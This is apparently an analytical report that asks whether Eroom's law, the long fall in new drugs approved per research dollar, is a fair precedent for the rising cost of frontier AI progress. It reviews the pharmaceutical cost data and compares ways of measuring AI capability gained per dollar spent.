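# Eroom's law in drug research as a precedent for the rising cost of AI progress

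## What Eroom's law says and why it bears on AI forecasts

Eroom's law is the observation that the number of new drugs approved per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. Jack Scannell, Alex Blanckley, Helen Boldon and Brian Warrington named it in 2012 in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, a paper in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, a reference to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. People usually cite Moore's law as an example of a technology that keeps getting better and cheaper, whereas over the same decades each new drug took more and more research spending.

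A new drug here means a new molecular entity (an active ingredient that the US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, had not approved before) or a new biologic (a medicine produced in living cells, such as an antibody). Research efficiency is the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars the industry spent on research. The 2012 paper put the fall in efficiency at about 80-fold. Scannell's later essay for the OECD, *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, puts it at roughly 100-fold. The two estimates imply similar rates of decline, since over sixty years, halving every nine and a half years gives a fall of about 80-fold and halving every nine years gives about 100-fold. Economists have disputed the data, and efficiency has risen modestly since 2010.

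Spending on drug research rose while the number of drugs approved did not fall. Scannell puts approvals at 20 to 30 a year until around 2010. If approvals stay flat while research efficiency halves every nine years, spending must double every nine years, or grow about 8% a year after inflation.

### From target to approval

A drug project usually starts with a target, most often a protein that researchers think plays a part in a disease. Chemists then test a large library of compounds against the target and modify the most promising ones. Researchers test the best of these in the laboratory and in animals, checking for toxicity and for some sign that the compound works in a model of the disease, such as an infected mouse. If the results are good enough, the company asks the regulator for permission to test the compound in people.

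Human trials have three phases. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the compound to help researchers find a safe dose. In phase 2, researchers look for early evidence of benefit in patients, typically up to a few hundred. In phase 3, they compare the compound with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then submits its data to the FDA, whose reviewers decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Most compounds that enter human trials never reach FDA review, so the cost of each approved drug includes the money spent on failures.

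### Better tools, fewer drugs per dollar

The record is puzzling because the tools improved so much. The 2012 paper lists several gains. Combinatorial chemistry, a way of making many related compounds at once, raised the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. DNA sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. High-throughput screening, in which robots run the tests, cut the cost of testing a library against a protein target about tenfold from the mid-1990s. Companies adopted these methods widely, so a failure to use them cannot explain the record.

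Part of the answer is that all three tools act on the early steps. If screening makes up 5% of a project's cost, making it free saves 5%, and any larger benefit has to come from sending better compounds into the trials. But this doesn't explain why research efficiency fell 80-fold, because cheaper early steps that failed to help would only leave it flat. Something else must have raised the cost of each approval, and Scannell and his co-authors proposed four causes.

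The better-than-the-Beatles problem is that good, cheap existing drugs raise the standard for new drugs and make them less valuable. The cautious-regulator problem is that regulators become less tolerant of risk after each accident and rarely relax afterwards. The throw-money-at-it tendency is the habit of adding staff and money to research without knowing what they yield. The basic research–brute force bias is the tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and mass screening raise a drug candidate's chance of working in patients.

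They also considered whether earlier researchers had already made the easiest discoveries, but gave this less weight than the other four explanations because so many potential drug targets remain untouched.

### The argument from precedent

Frontier cost is what developers spend to get a capability gain beyond the best existing model. Someone who takes the drug record as a precedent for AI is arguing roughly as follows:

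1. Frontier cost rises: each further gain in capability costs more than the one before.
2. Progress has looked steady anyway, because developers have raised their spending fast enough to cover the rising cost.
3. Spending cannot grow at that rate for ever.
4. So progress at the frontier will slow once spending growth does.

Suppose each gain costs twice as much as the last, and a developer doubles its spending every year. It makes one gain a year. If it then freezes its budget, the next gain takes two years, the one after that four, and the next eight. A forecaster could have foreseen this slowdown from the developer's rising spending, but not from its steady record of gains.

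Decent evidence suggests that progress at the frontier of AI is getting more expensive. In an early example from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate of AI-generated computer programs from about 65% to about 75%. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a more general argument in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, based on scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a language model's prediction error to its computation, data and model size. Ord reads them as evidence of extremely poor returns. He thinks better algorithms reduce the cost by a constant factor, but that it still grows exponentially.

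It is even clearer that spending has covered the difference. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the raw computing power of a frontier training system is growing about 3.55-fold a year, based on systems from 2022 to those planned for 2026. The computing power that a dollar buys is growing only about 1.39-fold a year, so spending is growing about 2.5-fold a year.

Growth at that pace soon runs into limits. The same post puts the cost of a 2024 training system at $4–5 billion. Eight more years of 2.5-fold annual growth would raise that above $6 trillion, more than the present annual output of any country except the United States and China. Josh You writes in a May 2026 newsletter, listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, that the leading laboratories can grow for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing power, since they do not yet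 use most of it. After that, he writes, continued scaling "would require an economic transformation".

The drug industry's spending per approval rose about a hundredfold in sixty years. AI spending would rise as much in five years if it grew 2.5-fold a year. Scannell explains that growing profits offset the rising cost of drug research for decades, and that financial returns on research did not begin to fall until around 2000. If AI has the same problem, it should appear much sooner.

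The conclusion is the weakest step. It holds only if frontier costs keep rising as they have, and several things could prevent that. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that further progress depends on how often engineers can double the efficiency of hardware, algorithms and systems, and concedes that nobody has yet found a pattern in those doublings as regular as Moore's law. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) raises the stronger objection that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI systems take over AI research. Drug research had no such feedback loop, since a new antibiotic does not help chemists find the next one.

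### Frontier cost and fixed-capability price

People who disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper are often talking about different quantities. The fixed-capability price, which is the cost of a level of AI performance that some model has already reached, has been falling very fast. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, collects two estimates of what developers charge for enough model use to reach a fixed benchmark score. One has the price falling 5- to 10-fold a year since 2023, and the other has it falling 13-fold a year on average. Investment in computing hardware has meanwhile grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade, according to the report.

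The same split exists in medicine, where patients pay less over time for existing drugs while new ones become more expensive to find. Scannell notes that generic versions of a drug often settle at around 10% of the price of the brand they replace.

So a falling price for last year's performance does not refute the argument from precedent. A bigger training budget does not prove it either, because the resulting gain in capability may also have grown. Frontier cost is the ratio of spending to capability gained, so calculating it requires a measure of capability as well as a dollar figure.

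Forecasts of when AI will first be able to do something depend on frontier cost, while forecasts of how many people will use what it can already do depend much more on the fixed-capability price. Genewein and colleagues argue that cheap access to today's capabilities could industrialise a good deal of mental work even if frontier capabilities stopped improving.

### Who has drawn the comparison

AI forecasters don't seem to use Eroom's law by name. The science journalist John Horgan comes close in *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*, a Scientific American opinion post that suggests the law may hold in many fields. He applies it to computer chips, arguing that keeping Moore's law going has taken more and more resources, but does not extend it to AI.

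Those who do write about AI mostly argue from the wider claim that ideas get harder to find. Its main source is a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found research productivity falling across many fields. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown measured how much less computation newer programs needed to match an old result. They cited an earlier version of Bloom's work and judged that rising investment had probably been important in sustaining progress. Private investment in AI start-ups had risen from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Fisher and Severini find that AI sceptics draw on the same source to argue that, if research productivity halves about every 13 years, we should not expect technology in general to accelerate.

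In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses the drug figures to dispute the prediction that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first, and cites the fall from over forty drugs per billion dollars in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He argues that automated researchers would face the same problem, because the pond empties no matter who is fishing. But he is disputing growth over many orders of magnitude. He allows that diminishing productivity may not severely threaten research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge, and a good part of a forecast for the next few years concerns research of that kind.

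Thorstad and Scannell also explain the decline in drug research productivity differently. Thorstad treats it as a case of good ideas running out. Scannell thinks the growing stock of cheap generic drugs is arguably the most important cause, and that it can make research in a disease area unrewarding even where ideas have not become harder to find. If Thorstad is right, the decline is part of a general pattern that we should expect to see in AI research too. But if it came from particular conditions in the drug business, as Scannell's explanation implies, the precedent applies to AI research only to the extent that it meets the same conditions.

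*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) gives a ratio of research spending to AI's yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, though it doesn't use the name Eroom's law. Spending rises from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while the gains shrink from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This is weak evidence because gains on such an exam shrink as scores approach 100%, whatever the research costs.

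Diminishing returns in AI were noticed long ago, but they are a poor guide to when progress will slow. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) reported them for most AI systems of its day, and a decade of very rapid progress followed. In a November 2024 comment on Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns*, the essayist Gwern Branwen wrote that returns in AI have diminished from the start and that the people building language models planned around curves that already included this. The important questions are how fast they diminish and why. Ord accepts the same curves but stresses in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026) that gains that need exponentially growing inputs can last only for a limited time.

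The drug record can help explain why progress becomes more expensive, but only if the data hold up, so this report first examines whether the decline in drug research productivity is real and whether it has ended. It then compares AI capability gains with spending. Finally, it considers five mechanisms that may have driven the drug decline and asks whether AI research shares them: past successes that leave fewer opportunities or make the remaining ones less valuable, regulation, spending that grows faster than the good uses for it, cheap early tests that pick the wrong candidates, and slow, expensive trials. A forecast should give the precedent only as much weight as these comparisons support.

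## Checking the drug record: is the decline real, and has it ended?

The efficiency of drug research fell from 1950 until around 2010, by far more than errors in the data could plausibly explain. It has stayed roughly flat since then, at a small fraction of its 1950s level. The main evidence for the fall is the series of approvals per dollar that Scannell and his co-authors published in 2012. Some studies of the cost of individual drugs, the industry's financial returns and the number of clinical trials seem to contradict that series.

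### How the 2012 series works

The authors counted each year's new drugs from every company, but they took their spending figures from the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), a trade association that surveys its members. These are mostly large companies. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) reports that a firm must spend at least $200 million a year on research, averaged over three years, to be eligible. The series therefore includes small biotechnology firms' drugs but not what those firms spent developing them. The 2012 paper puts the whole industry's spending since 2004 at 30–40% above that of PhRMA's members.

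This mismatch makes recent efficiency look better than it was. If PhRMA's members did nearly all drug research in 1950, but the whole industry spent 35% more than those members in 2010, then an 80-fold fall in measured efficiency would mean a true fall of about 108-fold.

A figure that halves every nine years falls by 7.4% a year, since 2^(−1/9) is about 0.926. The 80-fold estimate works out to a fall of 7.0% a year.

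The fall is so large that efficiency would still have declined even if the data contained sizeable errors. The early spending figures are probably the least reliable. If true spending in 1950 was twice the recorded amount, efficiency still fell 40-fold, with a halving time of about eleven years. True spending in 1950 would have to be 80 times the recorded amount for there to have been no fall.

Timing is another possible source of error. The calculation compares approvals with spending in the same year, but that money mostly pays for drugs that the FDA will approve years later. The paper repeats the calculation with a five-year lag between spending and approval and finds much the same pattern, as one would expect if spending grows steadily. At 8% growth a year, spending five years ago was about two-thirds of today's, so the lag raises the efficiency figure for every year by about 47% and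 leaves the rate of decline unchanged.

They also calculated the rate of decline separately for different ten-year periods and found fairly similar rates. So neither a single event, such as a new drug law, nor one bad stretch of data can explain the fall.

The inflation adjustment is harder to settle. *Counting Clinical Trials* (Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller, 2025) points out that no suitable price index for clinical trials exists. Scientists' pay and hospital charges may well rise faster than other prices. If they outpaced general inflation by two percentage points a year, that alone would have made research 3.3 times as expensive over sixty years, leaving only a 24-fold fall to explain. The cause of the higher cost makes no difference to a company paying the bills, but it matters to anyone who reads the series as evidence that discoveries have become harder to make.

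### What a single drug costs

The inverse of research efficiency is the cost of each approved drug. In the 2012 series, this cost is one industry total divided by another, but most researchers who study drug costs estimate it from data on individual drugs or trials.

Sertkaya and colleagues estimated the cost of developing a drug using prices from thousands of contracts that drug companies negotiated for clinical trials between 2000 and 2018. A phase 3 trial enrolled 630 patients on average, at about $53,000 each, or roughly $33 million per trial. Developers usually needed two or three such trials, so phase 3 cost about $89 million per drug. The other stages, from laboratory work to monitoring after approval, bring direct spending on a successful drug to $172.7 million.

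Companies also have to recover what they spend on failures. Only about 8.5% of candidates that enter preclinical testing, in the laboratory and in animals, reach the market, so preclinical work that costs $11.8 million per candidate costs about $139 million per approved drug. Adjusting every stage for failures in this way raises the total to $515.8 million. The last adjustment is for the cost of capital, which is what investors could have earned elsewhere in the years before the drug brings in money. At 11% a year after inflation, it raises the total to $879.3 million. The study's three estimates are all defensible, and the highest is five times the lowest.

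The best-known estimates are higher. In 2003, the economist Joseph DiMasi and his colleagues used confidential records from large drug companies to put the average cost at $802 million in 2000 dollars. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* (Jackson, Racz and colleagues, 2023) reports that their 2016 study covered 106 products from ten companies and put the cost at around $2.8 billion. Even after inflation, the cost more than doubled between the two studies, close to the pace Eroom's law implies. Critics have objected from the start that the samples were small and that nobody outside the companies could check the data.

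Wouters and colleagues (2020) avoided that problem by using figures that companies had published for investors. They found such figures for only 63 of the 355 drugs they considered, and most of these drugs came from small and mid-sized firms. According to *Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs*, they added the cost of failures using average success rates at each trial phase, then applied a 10.5% cost of capital.

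The newest estimate comes from the research organisation RAND. In *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) started with the total that 268 developers reported spending on research between 2014 and 2019. They estimated that this spending rises by about $6,500 for each additional month that a patient spends in a trial. They applied that figure to all the trials behind 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019.

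| Study | Data | Mean cost | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues (2016) | Confidential records, 106 products from ten large firms | About $2.8 billion | – |
| Wouters and colleagues (2020) | Investor reports, 63 drugs | $1.34 billion | $985 million |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | Trial contracts and FDA records, 2000–2018 | $879 million | – |
| Mulcahy and colleagues | Firms' public accounts, 38 drugs | $1.31 billion | $708 million |

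All four rows include failures and the cost of capital, so the remaining differences come from the companies and spending each team covered. Jackson and colleagues suggest that large developers have higher clinical costs, and that DiMasi's team assumed lower success rates. But Mulcahy and colleagues found that smaller firms spend about 38% more per patient-month than the twenty largest. If large firms do spend more per drug, they must be running bigger, longer or more trials.

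A few expensive drugs can also raise the average cost a lot. When Mulcahy and colleagues left out two of their 38 drugs, the mean cost fell by about a quarter, while the median hardly changed.

None of these figures converts easily into approvals per dollar. The FDA now approves about 50 new drugs a year. At $515.8 million each, with failures included, they would cost the industry about $26 billion. Yet the twenty largest companies alone spent $145.5 billion on research in 2023, according to BioSpace's *Pharma R&D ROI Spikes in 2023 as ‘Breakthroughs’ Re-Energize Industry*. Even allowing for inflation, the bottom-up estimate leaves out most of the industry's research spending. Some of the omitted money pays for trials of new uses for existing drugs, and some for trials that support marketing claims. Mulcahy and colleagues describe how hard it is to separate these trials from the work that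 leads to a first approval.

The 2012 series counts all this spending as spending on new drugs. If companies now put a larger share of their budgets into other research, efficiency will appear to fall even if new drugs are no harder to find. This could explain part of the decline but not most of it. Even if every research dollar went towards new drugs in 1950 and only one in five did by 2010, efficiency would still have fallen 16-fold.

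Studies disagree about whether the cost of developing a drug keeps rising. In *R&D Costs of New Medicines*, Simoens and Huys (2021) reviewed the published estimates, ranging from $944 million to $2.8 billion in 2019 prices, and thought that costs had increased over time. But such comparisons mix studies that used different methods. Durvasula and colleagues cite the contract data as evidence that costs were stable between 2000 and 2018. The two DiMasi studies share a method and show a steep rise, though only for large firms.

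### What investors earned

Companies seek approvals to make money, so financial returns are another measure of productivity. Scannell uses return on equity, which is a year's profit divided by the owners' capital. Ordinary accounts record research as a running cost, but he treats it as a long-term investment, like a factory, so the owners' capital includes the money they have put into research.

On this measure, returns stayed high and fairly steady from at least the 1960s until around 2000, even as research efficiency fell. They are now about the same as in other industries. The industry's profits were roughly twice its research spending in the early 1960s and are now less than its research spending. Sertkaya and colleagues see the same pressure in research spending as a share of sales, which rose from 11.9% in 2008 to 17.7% in 2019.

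Returns can diverge from research efficiency like this because they also depend on prices and the number of patients. Good returns before 2000 are therefore not evidence against Eroom's law, and poor returns since 2010 don't show that it still holds.

Each year the consultancy Deloitte estimates drug companies' internal rate of return, which is in effect the interest rate they earn on their research spending. The latest edition, *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* (2026), covers the late-stage drugs of twenty large companies. It compares what the companies spend on bringing these drugs to market, including failures, with what analysts expect the drugs to earn. The result is a forecast, since most of these drugs are not yet on sale. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* gives the starting figure for 2010.

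| Year | Mean return | Without GLP-1 drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 10.1% | |
| 2013 | 6.5% | |
| 2014 | 7.2% | |
| 2015 | 6.1% | |
| 2016 | 5.5% | |
| 2017 | 5.4% | |
| 2018 | 3.6% | |
| 2019 | 1.5% | |
| 2020 | 2.3% | |
| 2021 | 6.8% | |
| 2022 | 1.2% | |
| 2023 | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| 2024 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| 2025 | 7.0% | 2.9% |

The jump in 2021 and the collapse in 2022 are weak evidence about research. COVID-19 products entered the late-stage group with very large sales forecasts, then left it when regulators approved them. Deloitte describes the 2022 figure as partly a statistical artefact.

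The recovery since then depends on GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone and treat diabetes and obesity. Without them and related combination drugs, the return in 2025 was 2.9%, lower than the year before. The median company earned 4.0%, barely more than in 2024. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell told Lubroth that returns in recent years were probably below the cost of capital and that GLP-1 drugs are skewing the economics of the whole industry.

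The choice of companies may also explain part of the long decline before 2020. Deloitte began with twelve large firms and later moved to twenty. Scannell warns that firms attract analysts' attention after a run of successes, and that their results then tend to fall back towards the average. Productivity can therefore fall in a group of well-known companies even when it isn't falling across the industry.

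Deloitte's cost figures are more useful for dating the end of the decline. The average cost of taking a drug from discovery to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. US consumer prices rose by a little under half, so the real increase was about 50%. At the pace of the 2012 series, the real cost would have more than tripled. Even at large companies, which appear to have a continuing cost problem, costs have risen much more slowly than Eroom's law would predict.

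### The challenge from trial counts

Durvasula and colleagues pose the most serious challenge to the idea that research productivity has declined. Everyone agrees that approvals were roughly flat for decades, so the case for a decline depends on showing that companies put more and more into research. Durvasula and colleagues consider the spending data crude. The natural alternative is to count clinical trials, and Bloom and colleagues found a sharp increase when they did so in their 2020 paper.

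That count came from PubMed, an index that tags about 34 million biomedical publications by type. Bloom and colleagues counted those tagged "clinical trial". Durvasula and colleagues checked the tag and found that it was on many papers that only discuss trials and missing from some papers that report actual trials. Indexers also changed how they used the tag, so 19,937 papers from 2005 carry it but only 7,518 from 2006.

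To get a cleaner count, they trained their own classifier. They labelled about 3,000 papers by hand to check accuracy against, then had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, label 64,000 abstracts. Running GPT-4 on all 1.8 million candidate papers would have cost about $130,000, so they used its labels to train smaller, free models. These models classified 152,027 papers from 2010 to 2022 as reporting the results of a drug trial in people, and they estimate that about 82% of those papers actually do.

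The number of trials hardly changed after 2010, when there were 10,903, while the number of other papers that cite trials nearly doubled. Many of these are reviews and meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier trials. The authors estimate that such papers increased by 30% to 100% between 2013 and 2019. A count that includes some of them as trials will therefore overstate the growth in trials.

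Companies might have run the same number of trials while the quality of those trials changed. As a rough measure of quality, the authors looked at how often leading medical journals cite each trial. The pattern was the same every year, with nearly 70% of trials never cited by a leading journal. The share of trials with US public funding was also stable, as was the share by US authors, at roughly 30%.

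Even if the number of trials stayed flat, spending would rise if each trial cost more. For cost per trial, Durvasula and colleagues rely on the contract data, which they read as showing stable costs from 2000 to 2018. They conclude that the evidence is insufficient to reject the hypothesis that productivity has been stable since 2010.

They address several objections. Companies often leave failed trials unpublished, and if they did so increasingly, a real rise in trials might not show up in the journals. A 2024 study of about 600 psychiatric drug trials suggests that this bias had stabilized by the early 2000s. Researchers might also have begun to write fewer papers per trial, but by 2010 nearly all medical journals required a standard format that leaves little room for such changes.

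Durvasula and colleagues' case is weaker for laboratory research, where the cost of finding a drug candidate may have risen even if the cost of testing it did not. They find no evidence of such a rise and say that a large change should have left some trace in later stages. But the contract data can't show whether the cost rose, because Sertkaya and colleagues had no contracts for preclinical work. They assumed that preclinical work costs a fixed proportion of what trials cost, and took the ratio from DiMasi's team.

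A count of papers also gives a trial of thirty patients the same weight as a trial of ten thousand, and it includes academic studies of drugs that have been on the market for years, so it is an indirect guide to what companies spend on new drugs. Mulcahy and colleagues provide more direct support. Among the 146 firms for which they had complete records from 2014 to 2019, neither research spending nor the number of patient-months changed significantly.

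The census is good evidence that nothing dramatic happened to trials after 2010. It can't test the decline from 1950 to 2010, because it begins in 2010. The errors in Bloom's trial count don't affect the 2012 series, which doesn't use trial counts. Doubts about PhRMA's spending figures do apply to earlier years, but those figures would have to be wrong by a factor of 80 to produce the whole fall. Durvasula and colleagues do undermine the claim that productivity has kept falling, and Scannell largely agrees with them on this point.

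### What has happened since 2010

Scannell told Lubroth that drugs per billion dollars have "bumped around flat" since 2010. In his OECD essay, he describes a modest upturn, citing Ringel and colleagues' *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020). The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis, since any rise is small compared with the earlier fall. *The promises of quantitative systems pharmacology modelling for drug development* describes the cost of each new drug as levelling off by about 2010 and perhaps falling afterwards. In *The endless frontier?* (2020), Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues also describe a recent increase in productivity.

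Some writers still present the law as current. The Century of Bio blog post *AI Versus Eroom's Law* credits Scannell with showing that the decline has steadily continued. That claim is hard to reconcile with what Scannell told Lubroth.

The break from the trend is large. If efficiency had kept halving every nine years, by 2025 it would have been less than a third of its 2010 level. A forecaster who extended sixty years of very regular data by fifteen years would have been wrong by a factor of about three. That should count against treating rising research costs in AI as a law that must continue, however well the trend fits so far.

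The change came from a rise in approvals, which Scannell says have roughly doubled since 2010. If approvals doubled while the ratio stayed flat, real spending must have doubled too, so companies were not spending less. Durvasula and colleagues report only a small rise in approvals between 2005 and 2021, most of it in the last two years. They may see less growth because they count new molecular entities, while Scannell also includes new biologics.

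Following Ringel and colleagues, Scannell attributes much of the upturn to genetics, which has made it easier to match a drug to patients who share the same underlying fault. Many of these patients have rare diseases. As approvals rose, the number of eligible patients per new drug fell. If a company used to produce one drug a year for 100,000 patients and now produces two for 50,000 each, its approvals have doubled but the number of people it can help has not changed.

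In 2025, drugs for rare diseases still made up 36% of the late-stage drugs that Deloitte follows, but only 18% of the expected value. So part of the recovery since 2010 reflects a change in what companies make rather than a gain in efficiency.

The most recent figures are rough, but they fit a flat ratio of new drugs to research spending. Century of Bio puts approvals at around 50 a year. Dividing that by the $145.5 billion that the twenty largest companies spent in 2023 gives 0.34 new drugs per billion dollars. This overstates the ratio, because the approvals include drugs from every company. The twenty largest accounted for about 74% of research spending in 2019 among the publicly traded firms that Mulcahy and colleagues studied. If that share still holds, total spending is nearer $195 billion and the ratio is about 0.26.

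*Talking About Eroom's Law*, a personal blog post, uses FDA approvals and PhRMA's spending figures to get about 0.4 for 2012 to 2015, followed by a small rise up to 2024. PhRMA's figures cover fewer companies and the dollars are not the same, so the gap between 0.4 and 0.26 is not evidence of a new decline.

Spending by the top twenty companies rose 4.5% between 2022 and 2023, from $139.2 billion, which was about the rate of inflation. Deloitte reports that in 2025, 17 of the twenty companies it tracks raised their research spending, while the number of their late-stage drugs fell 4.6%. The cost per drug rose by a fifth that year, from $2.23 billion to $2.67 billion. One year is weak evidence in such a noisy series, and the figures for 2026 are not complete. But if approvals stay near 50 and spending keeps climbing like this, research efficiency will begin to fall again.

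### What an approval count misses

The 2012 series counts every approval equally, although new drugs differ enormously in value. Scannell gives the example of the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, which allowed billions of people to return to normal life and will bring in hundreds of billions of dollars. But most new drugs are only slightly better than what doctors already have, and earn little.

GLP-1 drugs show how quickly one group of products can come to account for much of the forecast value of drug research. Obesity drugs made up 1% of the forecast value of Deloitte's late-stage group in 2022 and about 25% in 2025. Deloitte counts each use of a drug separately and expects about 9% of these uses to bring in around 70% of sales, after allowing for the risk of failure. More than half have forecast peak sales below $250 million a year. A few very successful drugs could therefore make research far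 more valuable without visibly changing the number of approvals per dollar.

It is hard to tell which way this biases the long record. Scannell calls the years from about 1940 to 1970 a golden age, and nearly all antibiotics date from before 1970. If early drugs did more good on average than later ones, the health benefit per research dollar fell by even more than 80-fold. If vaccines and obesity drugs turn out to be as valuable as they now look, they have made up some of that loss since 2010.

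Weighting each drug by its sales doesn't solve the problem, since sales depend on price, and a cheap antibiotic can save more lives than an expensive cancer drug. The years of healthy life patients gain would be a better measure, but Scannell doubts anyone can calculate them very precisely. Doctors take years or decades to learn how best to use a drug, and diagnosis, surgery and other treatments change in the meantime.

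## Measuring cost per capability gain in AI

Drug research can divide FDA approvals by spending, but AI research has no agreed count of successes. The closest equivalent would be a count of released models, but models do not have to meet a common standard of capability, as new drugs must to satisfy the FDA. Measuring AI progress per dollar therefore requires choosing what to count as output and which spending to count as input. The choice of output can reverse the result. On one common measure of capability, progress per dollar of capital spending fell by more than 40% between 2025 and 2026, while on another it rose more than fourfold.

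### Choosing the output

The simplest output to measure is points on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Anyone can check the score, and the test stays the same from year to year. But gains shrink near the maximum score, as happened on MMLU. Readers can also easily mistake one method's cost curve for the whole field's. CSET extended its estimates for AI-generated programs beyond the $100 million model, projecting that programs from a billion-dollar model would pass about 80% of tests and those from a trillion-dollar model 90%. Record pass rates had already exceeded those figures because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

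The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. It puts easy and hard benchmarks on one scale, so the best score can keep rising after models have nearly mastered the older tests. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 one point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. The index's drawback is that a point doesn't correspond to anything outside the tests.

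METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, devised a measure called the time horizon. It is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The rate is usually 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Hours are easier to interpret than index points. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimate that the horizon has recently doubled about every four months. But METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the best models had already reached that length, so the latest part of the trend is uncertain.

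Revenue is a useful measure because it reflects what customers find useful, and companies report it in dollars. But it also rises when more people pay for abilities that models have had for a year, so it doesn't separate new capability from wider use of old capability. Similarly, someone who judged drug research by its financial returns would have missed Eroom's law for decades.

### Choosing the input

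Outsiders can most easily estimate the cost of the final training run, the long computation that produces the released model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a current frontier run at about $500 million and projects $1–10 billion for the next generation. It estimates that training computation is growing fivefold a year. If a dollar buys 1.39 times as much computing each year as the year before, the estimate in *Slowdown After 2028*, the cost of a run grows about 3.6-fold a year.

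Counting only the final training run leaves out the cost of the research that led to it, just as counting only a drug's last successful trial would. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. At that ratio, a $500 million final run would be part of about $5 billion in research and development computing. The ratio can also change, so the cost of final runs could stay flat while the total cost of research rose.

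Spending on all research computing is a better match for the drug series, which includes the money companies spend on failures. But developers rarely publish this figure, and what it covers is changing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If those models do work that engineers used to do, computing costs will rise even if the total cost of research does not.

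Economists who study research productivity often use the number of researchers instead. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that total staff at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025. But total staff includes people who do no research, and researchers' pay is only around a third of the cost of training a frontier model, by one estimate.

Capital spending on data centres and chips is the easiest figure to find, since the largest technology companies publish it every quarter, but it is the least specific to research. The same data centres also run cloud services and AI models for customers. The equipment lasts for years and companies buy it ahead of need, so part of what they spent in 2026 will support models that come out later.

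Any of these inputs must be adjusted for prices, but Cunningham and colleagues say no existing price index suits AI research, because computing gets cheaper quickly while wages do not. They propose calculating the growth in research effort by subtracting the growth in input prices from the growth in spending. For computing, the adjustment is large. If spending rises 77% and each dollar buys 1.39 times as much, the quantity of computing grows to about 2.5 times its previous level.

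Measuring inputs by quantity is better for judging whether discoveries have become harder to make. But the argument from precedent depends on how long developers can afford to continue, and dollars are the better measure of that. Ordinary inflation of a few per cent a year makes little difference when spending grows this fast.

### One year's spending, worked twice

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans, so the 2026 total may be higher.

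Suppose the best ECI score rises 15 points in both 2025 and 2026. Each point then costs $27 billion in 2025 and $48 billion in 2026, an increase of 77%. At this rate, points per dollar would halve about every 15 months. Drug research followed the same pattern, with approvals staying flat while spending grew, but approvals per dollar took nine years to halve.

If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold a year. A horizon of one hour at the start of 2025 then becomes eight hours by the end of that year and 64 hours by the end of 2026, a gain of seven hours in the first year and 56 in the second. Each hour gained costs $59 billion in 2025 but $13 billion in 2026, so a dollar buys about 4.5 times as much horizon in 2026 as in 2025.

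### Why the sign flips

The two calculations are compatible. Both use the same spending and assume steady progress, but steady progress on the ECI means adding the same number of points each year, while on the time horizon it means multiplying by the same factor each year.

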